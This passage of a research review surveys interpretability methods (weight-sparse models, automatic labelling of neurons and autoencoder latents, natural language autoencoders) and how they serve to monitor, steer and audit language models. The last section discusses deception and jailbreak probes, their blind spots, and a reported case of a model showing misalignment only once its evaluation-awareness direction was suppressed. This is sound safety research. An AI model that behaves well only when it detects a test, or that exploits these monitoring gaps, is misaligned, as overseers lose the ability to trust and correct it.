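Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked at weights without choosing tasks first. They deleted one weight at a time from the feed-forward layers and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule $f$, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule held and calculated

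$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

where $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored by the rule. A good rule has a recovery near 1, and restoring the weight everywhere else has a recovery near 0. The *import* rule achieved both almost exactly.

On new text, rules worked reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and about 10% in a sparse model that Drori trained on children's stories. The rate was 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia 70M. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so they would miss weights with more abstract roles. Part of the gap may also arise because a dense model spreads its computation over far more weights, and each one's effect may be too small to measure well.

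Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability.

### Separate channels for information

Other designs restrict where information can go. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) divides the residual stream into two parts that add up to the usual vector. Only attention writes to the first, which starts as the token embedding, and only the feed-forward layers write to the second.

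They also divided each vector into channels, one per attention head. In the strictest version, the matrices that carry content keep the channels separate. In the version they recommend, attention can pass content between channels, but only by multiplying a whole channel by one number. With six heads, a 6-by-6 table shows how strongly each channel feeds into the others.

Strict separation raised the validation loss by 8% and the recommended version raised it by 2.5%, both relative to a baseline that already had two streams. In another experiment, using two streams instead of one raised the loss by about 3%, so the recommended version's total increase over a one-stream model is probably closer to 6%.

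Deleting the first stream from a trained model increased the loss by 36%, and deleting the second increased it by 9.5%. The two streams therefore carry different information, but the result doesn't show that either is easier to interpret. Each channel in the basic model has 86 numbers, and features could overlap within a channel as they do in an ordinary residual stream. The design makes it easier to trace which component sent information than to tell what the information means.

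### Whether the overlap moves elsewhere

SoLU is the clearest example of how reducing overlap among the visible units can leave overlap elsewhere in the network. Monet and MoE-X raise the same concern, because each model's experts all write to one residual stream. If each of Monet's 262,144 experts added its own direction, those directions would have to overlap. The chess scores and removal experiments concern neurons and experts, so they don't show whether overlap in the stream changed.

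Extra capacity may not reduce overlap either, since a network could use it to store features it would otherwise have dropped. A network can also reduce overlap by storing fewer features. In one of the toy experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, a dense network with six dimensions represented ten features, while three experts with two dimensions each represented eight in total.

Even when features don't overlap, a neuron may respond to more than one of them, as the rotated "red" and "circle" directions showed. Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean less overlap, whether or not the features line up with neurons. The capacity argument is therefore incomplete without a reason for features to line up with individual units. ReLU provides one inside feed-forward layers, and sparse weights provide one in the residual stream as well.

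Weight sparsity is the most thorough way to keep features apart because it applies to every weight matrix. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that it guarantees sparse interactions with no interference weights. But in the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained, some concepts in the harder tasks were still spread over several units that also did other things. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to any network, or that their models, with thousands of units per layer instead of millions, were still too narrow.

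### Whether cleaner units are narrower

A clean unit in a weight-sparse circuit can represent a broad feature. The quotation circuit has one neuron for any opening quotation mark and another for its type, rather than a neuron for each kind of mark. This is an example of composition, like representing colour and shape separately. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also describe a neuron that responds to numbers in general, although its inputs are narrow. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

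Different kinds of sparsity should favour neurons of different breadth. Suppose the outputs of ten later neurons depend on whether a text is deceptive, whatever the setting. This takes ten connections if the network has one deception neuron, but thirty if it has separate neurons for deception in exams, business letters and fiction. A limit on the number of weights therefore favours the shared neuron, unless the later neurons respond differently in different settings.

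MoE-X's router creates the opposite incentive because it favours experts with few active neurons. An expert that uses a single neuron for "deception in exams" therefore has an advantage over one that uses separate neurons for "deception" and "exam". The same incentive leads sparse autoencoders to learn narrow latents. These are predictions from the training methods, and researchers could test them by training both designs on the same text and comparing the range of inputs that activates each neuron.

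### Results at larger sizes

These networks are much smaller than today's largest open models, which have trillions of parameters. The largest Monet model has 4.1 billion parameters, and the medium MoE-X uses 555 million per token. Kerce and Fox tested models of about 29 million parameters. Gao and colleagues could not scale weight-sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable.

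Within these ranges, making weight-sparse models wider at a fixed number of nonzero weights improved both their performance and their circuits. Monet's gap to dense models did not shrink with size, and with worked examples, it was largest in the largest model.

Attempts to extend Monet are at an early stage. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures* is a status report and a call for collaborators. In a reply to *Research log Monet PEER sparse experts*, a researcher who had trained increasingly sparse experts reports that, at first, clustering residual-stream vectors could find everything the experts specialised in. Further work showed that this finding was incomplete, but clustering is a useful baseline for any claim that experts are specialised.

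Special designs may also be less necessary than their developers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder latents. Cammarata's vision networks became much easier to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements.

Gao and colleagues propose using weight-sparse models as readable counterparts to dense models, and do not expect them to replace the leading models. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activation vectors between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal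 for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The bridges are a kind of sparse autoencoder, so a readable counterpart describes the dense model only as accurately as the bridges translate. The counterpart would need to cover only the behaviour of interest, however, and Gao and colleagues suggest training one on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception.

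## Automatic labelling of features

Even a network made entirely of clean units would be hard to understand without descriptions of what the units do. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has 458,752 neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024), a human expert described 100 of them, taking about 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, describing them all would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels, and much of the evidence about the specialisation of neurons and latents depends on those labels.

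### Labelling and simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced what became the standard procedure:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and find the passages that activate the unit.
2. Show some of these passages to a second language model, the explainer, and ask it for a short label.
3. Use other passages to test how well the label predicts the unit's activations.

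They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 as the explainer. For each neuron, they chose the 20 passages that activated it most from a set of 50,000 (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024).

The third step tests the label by simulation scoring. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, reads the label and a passage, then predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

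Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "She lied about her exam" are 0, 9, 0, 0 and 3. Given the label "words for dishonesty", the simulator might predict 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between the actual and predicted activations is 0.94, even though the label omits exams. Strong activations affect the score most, so a label can omit what causes the weaker ones and still score well.

GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, and most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the paper reports that just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The average score was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models.

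Low scores could mean that the neurons were mixtures or that the labelling was poor. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easy to label, by repeatedly writing a label for a direction and then adjusting the direction to fit it. In one layer, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. This suggests that the layer contained clearer units than its neurons, but the search was designed to raise the score, so the comparison favours the directions.

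### Trained explainers

Choi and colleagues followed the same procedure but trained both the explainer and the simulator. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons and used a trained simulator to pick the best label for each neuron. They then trained an explainer on the winning labels and took the best of its 25 attempts for every neuron in the Llama model, for about 5 cents per neuron.

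Writing many candidate labels helps because their quality varies widely. For one neuron, a label about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

On the 100 neurons that the human expert described, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert tried about three labels per neuron, compared with the explainer's 25. When Choi and colleagues used an untrained simulator, which was closer to the original method, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's. Much of the apparent improvement over 0.151 therefore comes from the trained simulator, which may have learned links between labels and activations that a human reader wouldn't recognise. The models and texts also differed from those used in 2023. Still, the average of 0.38 suggests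 that some of the low scores in 2023 came from the labelling method rather than from the neurons.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute for dictionaries with millions of latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a scoring model is given the label and predicts whether each passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the scoring model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

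Fuzzing and detection scores reveal different mistakes. Suppose a latent is active on "the" only in mathematical prose, and its label is just "the word *the*". The label would score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but badly on detection because nearly every passage contains "the".

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the passages that activated the latents. Fuzzing agreed with these ratings best. The costs below are for scoring with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, except for embedding, which uses a much smaller model to measure how similar a label and a passage are:

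| Score | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Sparse autoencoder latents scored much higher than neurons, and latents from larger dictionaries scored higher than those from smaller ones. Narrow latents are probably easier to describe precisely. If so, researchers who choose a dictionary by its label scores will tend to choose one with specialised latents, even if the network uses broader features.

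### Labels that are too narrow or too vague

Labelling from the strongest activations can make a broad unit look specialised. Suppose a neuron responds to all deception, with activations of 8 to 10 on cheating in exams, 4 to 7 on deceptive business letters and 2 to 5 on deception in fiction. If the collection contains at least 20 passages about cheating in exams, they will fill the top 20, and the explainer will reasonably label the neuron "cheating in exams". Testing the label on the next-highest passages could seem to confirm it, because many of those may also be about exams.

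Paulo and colleagues found this effect when they compared labels written from the top passages with labels written from the whole range of activations. Labels from the top passages were more specific and better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the latent, but they missed more of the passages that activated it weakly. Sampling from the whole range sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful.

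A label's recall is the share of activating passages that it covers, and its precision is the share of passages it covers that activate the unit. Paulo's research group, EleutherAI, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" has high recall but low precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" has high precision but low recall. According to EleutherAI, simulation scoring favours recall, so it tends to give the broad label a higher score.

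Vague labels can also make a mixed unit look coherent. If a neuron responds to misleading business letters and to tax tables, an explainer might call it a neuron for "formal documents". This label would pass a test against random web text, but it would fail a test against contracts and honest letters, which are formal documents that don't activate the neuron.

The instructions can also make labels vague, because an explainer that must find a common pattern will usually suggest one even when the examples share none. To avoid this, *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a labelling prompt that instructs the explainer to answer "Unlabelable" if the examples have no common pattern.

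The choice of text can mislead human readers as well. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron often had an obvious theme, but the theme changed when the researchers used a different dataset. Each dataset covered only a narrow part of the language, so none showed everything the neuron responded to.

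Researchers now use far more varied text. Choi and colleagues combined 10 billion tokens of web pages with a million chatbot conversations. The choice of text still matters. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the 131,000 latents in a Gemma dictionary were never active on a 10-million-token sample of web text, compared with 1% on text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website, by changing the form of a sentence while keeping its meaning. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. If a latent's label names a subject but the latent is active on a sentence in only one of the two alphabets, the label is too broad.

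### Units with several roles

Most labelling methods give each neuron a single description, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). If 60% of a neuron's activating passages concern Colorado and 40% concern tornadoes, the label "Colorado" misses the second role but may still score fairly well. In a detection test with 100 activating and 100 random passages, it would correctly classify about 160, or 80%.

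*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows a unit to have several descriptions, or none, and scores how polysemantic the unit is. More simply, the prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tells the explainer to keep specific names that recur, even in a minority of the passages. Choi and colleagues wrote separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. One neuron responded positively to eastern places, such as the east coast, and negatively to the Pacific Northwest. Separate labels let readers see that the two roles are related.

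Allowing more descriptions creates a new problem, because a longer list always covers the examples at least as well as a shorter one. A list with one description per passage would cover them perfectly but be useless. The number of descriptions also depends on how finely the method groups the passages. A neuron that responds to all deception could receive separate descriptions for deception in exams, letters and fiction, and so look polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping a neuron's activations by their causes and effects instead of by subject.

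### A deception latent with 70% recall

A label can look accurate even when the latent misses some of the cases the label describes. Suppose a million texts include 1,000 deceptive ones, of which 300 are exams. A latent is active on the other 700 deceptive texts and on nothing else, because a narrower latent for deception in exams has absorbed its role on the exams. The explainer reads passages that activate the broad latent and labels it "deception".

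| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts | 700 | 300 |
| Other texts | 0 | 999,000 |

A standard detection test might use 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 random texts that don't. The first 100 are all deceptive, so the label fits them. A set of 100 random texts will include a deceptive exam only about 3% of the time, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

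To find the gap, a researcher has to start from the concept, collecting deceptive texts without looking at the latent's activations. Among 1,000 such texts in the same proportions, the latent would be active on only 700, so its recall for deception is 70%. Breaking recall down by setting would be more informative, because it is 100% on letters and fiction and zero on exams.

The 300 missed exams also make the label less precise than it seems. Only 700 of the 1,000 texts it covers activate the latent, so its precision is 70%. "Deception, except in exams" would be a better label. As with the latents for S and "short", the gap doesn't show that the network itself uses separate features.

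Such gaps occur in real dictionaries. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) studied a Gemma dictionary with about a million latents. For each latent tested, a language model read 15 activating passages and wrote ten new ones like them. The researchers then counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. Among 1,347 latents that were easy to describe, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

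The new passages were close imitations. People who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of those that failed to activate the latent, and 83% of those that activated it, to be indistinguishable from the originals. Average recall on such passages fell as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if absorption were part of the cause. The researchers had to exclude nearly 80% of the sampled latents, mostly because these were rarely active or needed longer passages, so the results apply to the more common and simpler ones.

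This method would probably miss the gap in the deception example. None of the passages that activate the latent are about exams, so the imitations would probably be letters and stories too.

### Labels for what a unit does to the output

The tests so far check whether a label predicts when a unit is active, but not whether the network uses the unit for that concept. Bills and colleagues proposed a causal test, ablation scoring, in which the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations while the model runs. The score is

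$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{label}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

where $D_{\text{label}}$ is how much this changes the model's output, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is how much the output changes if the neuron's average activation is used instead. A perfect label scores 1, and a label no better than the average scores 0. They mostly used correlation instead because this test was too expensive.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested automatically generated labels more strictly. The researchers checked whether each neuron was active on all text about the concept in its label, and only that text, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even for the most confident labels, error rates were high and changing the neuron had little or no effect.

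A weak causal effect doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Many neurons may carry the same concept, so changing one may have little effect. More recent labels, including those of Tigges and colleagues, have also done better on causal tests.

Some units are also easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made a Gemma model produce words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple pattern. They therefore introduced intervention scoring, which generates text with and without the latent's direction added and measures how much the altered text raises the probability a scoring model assigns to the label. They compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a few words, which is easy to describe. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some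 latents that seemed uninterpretable may only have had the wrong kind of label.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the input and output labels of 215 latents in a small Gemma model, all with well-supported labels of both kinds. The two labels described the same concept for only 29.3% of the latents. For another 63.7%, the concepts were different but related. For example, one latent was active on tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu. For the remaining 7%, the labels had no clear connection. One of these latents was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

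The related pairs show that a latent's input can look narrower than its output, or the reverse. Such pairs are unsurprising in a model that predicts the next word, since destinations often follow a mention of tourism. One latent was active on Mswati III, the king of Swaziland, and promoted "Prince", "Royal" and "King". Its input is specialised for one monarch, but its output concerns royalty in general. If latents for other monarchs had the same effect, the model would have specialised inputs and a shared output, much like separate deception neurons that all add the same direction.

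*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* labels a latent with a concept if the latent is active on the concept itself. If the latent is instead consistently active just before the concept appears, its label is "say" followed by the concept.

### Agents that run experiments

In the standard procedure, an explainer can only guess from the passages it receives, but an agent can test its guesses. MAIA, an early example from 2024, labels neurons in image models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it can generate an image, edit it and measure how the neuron's activation changes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works similarly on language models. In each round it studies the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026)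 ranks its hypotheses on seven measures.

Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, writes prompts that should activate the latent if the label is right, and others on closely related subjects that should not activate it. If fewer than 80% of the prompts in either group give the expected result, DAFI revises the label. Testing with closely related subjects guards against vague labels better than comparing with random text.

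DAFI's input labels scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. Its output labels scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method that labels each latent once, from the words it promotes. DAFI can revise a label up to ten times using the same measures that produce its final score, which probably explains part of this advantage.

An agent like this could discover that the latent in the deception example doesn't activate on prompts about exams. If three of its ten deceptive prompts were about exams, only 70% would activate the latent, and the agent would revise the label. If only one in twenty were, 95% would activate it and the label would pass. Telling the agent to vary the setting would therefore help.

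DAFI uses about 760,000 tokens per latent, or about 12 billion for a dictionary of 16,000 latents. Agents are therefore more practical for checking a few important latents than for labelling a whole dictionary.

### Describing activation vectors in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use natural language autoencoders to describe whole activation vectors instead of labelling units. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Both models first learn from summaries and are then trained to reduce the reconstruction error. In the versions the researchers evaluated, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activation vectors.

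This method doesn't require choosing a dictionary size, and its descriptions can combine concepts freely. But the verbaliser's descriptions often contain false claims about the text. For example, a description may identify the right dynasty but name a king the passage doesn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than those about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true.

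Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the vector, not that it correctly explains what the vector does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, because the training objective does not require the claims to be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, so the models probably weren't using a private code. In another test, a description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activation vectors and steered the model with the difference. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time. It therefore seems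 to have been planning the original rhyme, but other claims in the descriptions could still be false.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that as training continued, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final stage of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

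These descriptions don't show whether features are specialised or shared. "A student is hiding that they cheated in an exam" would be accurate in either case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal the geometry of a model's representations.

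## Consequences for monitoring, steering and auditing

Monitoring means detecting a named behaviour as it happens, and steering or editing means changing it. Auditing means looking for problems, including ones nobody has named in advance. Shared directions and specialised features make different parts of this work easier.

### What a monitor gains and loses

A shared deception direction would let one probe detect deception in every setting, including those missing from its training data. With specialised features, the probe would miss deception in those settings unless their directions overlapped with the ones it had learned. This may be why probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detected sycophantic lies.

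The drawback of a broad monitor is false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain real deception and another 20,000 contain fiction with lying characters. A monitor that reads a shared direction might flag all 21,000, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. A monitor that reads only the features for exams and letters would not flag the fiction, but if exams and letters account for 600 of the deceptive conversations, it would miss the other 400.

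The false alarms are easier to fix than the gaps. If the model also has a direction for fiction, the monitor can subtract the fiction reading from the deception reading. If each reading is either 0 or 1, the result is 1 for real deception, 0 for a lying character and −1 for honest fiction. The gaps go unnoticed until someone collects examples from the missing settings.

Even a shared direction may be hard to read in an unfamiliar combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example with three artificial features, two of them active at a time. The training data paired the first feature with the second and the second with the third, while the test data paired the first with the third. When features outnumbered dimensions, linear probes failed on new combinations like this one. Even a sparse autoencoder trained on the correct feature values failed to reconstruct the new pair, but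 sparse coding, which searches for a few directions that fit each input, succeeded. A probe could similarly fail to detect deception in exams if its training examples included deception and exams but never both together.

### Latents against plain probes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might seem suited to monitoring, because a latent that stands for a concept should ignore accidental cues in the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each task, they trained k-sparse probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents instead of neurons, and compared them with five methods that use the activation vectors directly.

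Their main test compares two hypothetical researchers, one with only the five plain methods and one who can also use SAE probes. On each task, both pick the method that does best on validation data and apply it to the test data. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

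The researchers then changed the test data in eight tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probes. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 when the sentences were in French, and it wasn't active on the French translation of the phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't specify a language. The latent was specialised for English, though the model may have a direction for living rooms that works in both languages.

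Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes beat plain probes on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% when both used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also use the whole text.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a task closer to real monitoring. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, additions meant to get a model to comply. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for an innocent task, such as a word count. The 3,850 final test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

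A plain linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 latents fit it, but were clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These probes had a lower AUC than probes trained on the original activation vectors, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that mattered mostly for generalisation, and testing only on familiar prompts would have missed this loss.

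The linear probe succeeded on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data, which is evidence of a direction that covers many kinds of harmful request. But some of these jailbreaks were role-play prompts similar to those in the training data, so the direction may be less general than the score of 0.999 implies. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the probe may have combined many concepts instead of finding a single one for harmful intent. This makes little difference for monitoring as long as the combination keeps detecting harmful requests.

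### What steering changes

Subtracting a shared deception direction should reduce deception in every setting, including untested ones, but it could also make the model worse at writing lying characters or explaining how a fraud works. Removing a feature specific to deception in exams would preserve those abilities, but the model would still write misleading business letters.

Shi and colleagues describe a refusal latent with a wide effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added harmful intent to the questions. Suppressing that one latent raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers did not report what else suppressing it affected.

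Editing with narrow latents can require removing many of them. In an experiment by Marks and others, also described by Shi and colleagues, a classifier learned to predict people's professions from data in which gender alone was enough to identify the profession. Marks and others found 67 latents in a small Pythia model that influenced the classifier. A person read examples for each latent and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing 55 random latents had no effect. In a larger Gemma model, the same procedure raised this accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%.

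This is one of the better cases for sparse autoencoders, because the edit didn't require data that separated gender from profession. But the person doing the editing knew which cue to look for, and the researchers didn't compare the edit with removing a single gender direction found by a probe. That comparison would show whether the model spread gender over dozens of features or the autoencoder split a shared direction.

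### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of four places across two Gemma models. The concepts came from the automatic labels of sparse autoencoder latents, which should have favoured the autoencoders. The other trained methods learned from up to 144 synthetic examples per concept.

For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing the concept into its answer. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

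| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

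The harmonic mean is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5% of the answers included the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent, at least to a limited degree. With prompting, at least 44% met all three criteria to that degree.

Probes were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a good monitor can be nearly useless for steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples made them much better at detection but no better at steering. The detection scores may be weak evidence of how well these methods detect abstract concepts such as deception, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

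In AxBench, stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions. But AxBench doesn't check whether steering also introduces other concepts, so it can't show whether broad directions have more side effects than narrow ones.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because of poor labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and matched each tag to the latent whose activity followed it most closely. They kept the 50 best matches that passed a test of their effect on the output. On several forums, these latents steered a Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting.

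The result shows that some latents steer well and that the public labels often fail to identify them. Because the researchers kept only the topics that matched best, it doesn't show that a dictionary will contain a good latent for whatever concept a developer wants to control. They call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than for products.

Better labels may not be enough to choose between similar latents. In a 2026 test, Shi and colleagues used ten groups of latents with similar descriptions but different effects, and asked a language model which latent in a group would steer a given prompt. Using the passages that activated each latent, the model scored 0.457, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding the words each latent promoted and the later latents it affected improved the score to 0.355.

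Steering can damage a model's output even when a latent has correctly located its concept. Shi and colleagues report that erasing a concept in image generators by suppressing latents left visible faults in 43 to 61% of images, compared with 1 to 2% without steering. Using the latents only to find the affected parts of the image, then replacing those parts, reduced the rate for one method from 57% to 16%.

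### Finding problems nobody named

The "toxic persona" latent is the clearest example of finding a concept through a dictionary, since OpenAI's researchers did not have to guess beforehand that a persona was involved.

Latents have also helped researchers find faults in data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only their harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training their probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the plain probe's score of 0.999.

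Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels in a grammar dataset. Three language models, voting by majority, judged 25% of the labels wrong. But they later found that a plain logistic regression probe could identify the same kind of errors. They could also discover what such a probe had learned by running it on other text and reading the passages where it scored highest. Latents still have the advantage of separating cues that a plain probe combines into a single score.

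Comparing two versions of a model is easier than listing everything in either, but the method used to compare them can create apparent differences. Shi and colleagues describe crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both versions. A crosscoder found latents that belonged to only one version when it used one form of the sparsity penalty, but found none when it used another.

Some audits need only one direction. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in a test until researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated, when the misalignment rate rose to 8%. Auditors could use the same direction across many tests if the model represents "this is a test" the same way in all of them. If it had a separate feature for each kind of test, auditors could suppress one and still miss the others.

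### Whether a list of features could be complete

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the goal of interpretability as something like an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". An auditor with such a tool could check every feature and report that none was dangerous. The case against relying on a list of features in this way has four premises:

1. To show that a model has no dangerous feature, an auditor needs a list of all its features.
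2. Existing dictionaries leave features out.
3. Nobody can tell when a larger dictionary has captured the rest.
4. A missing feature could be a dangerous one.

If all four are true, an audit based on a list can find danger but can't rule it out.

There is good evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. Autoencoders missed many of the known features in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. Shi and colleagues report that when Leask and colleagues added every clearly new latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, the reconstruction error fell by about 10%.

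Many of the missing entries may be only narrower versions of listed ones. With 50 kinds of misconduct and 1,000 settings, a model that combined shared features would need 1,050 entries, while one with a separate feature for every combination would need 50,000. An auditor of the first model could check "deception" once and skip "deception in exams". This works only if the model has the shared feature and the deception latent still activates on deception in exams, rather than a narrower latent activating in its place.

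Nobody can yet check whether a list of a network's features is complete. Shi and colleagues propose a benchmark built on a trained network whose features researchers know independently. Models trained on board games come closest, since the rules and positions supply part of the list. But a method that passed this benchmark could still miss features in a language model.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) suggest proving a limit on how much the details omitted from an analysis could affect the behaviour that matters. If this worked, an incomplete list of features could still support a guarantee. They want to adapt renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to predict large-scale behaviour while ignoring fine detail. So far this is a research agenda, and a rare trigger with a large effect would be a hard case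 for it.

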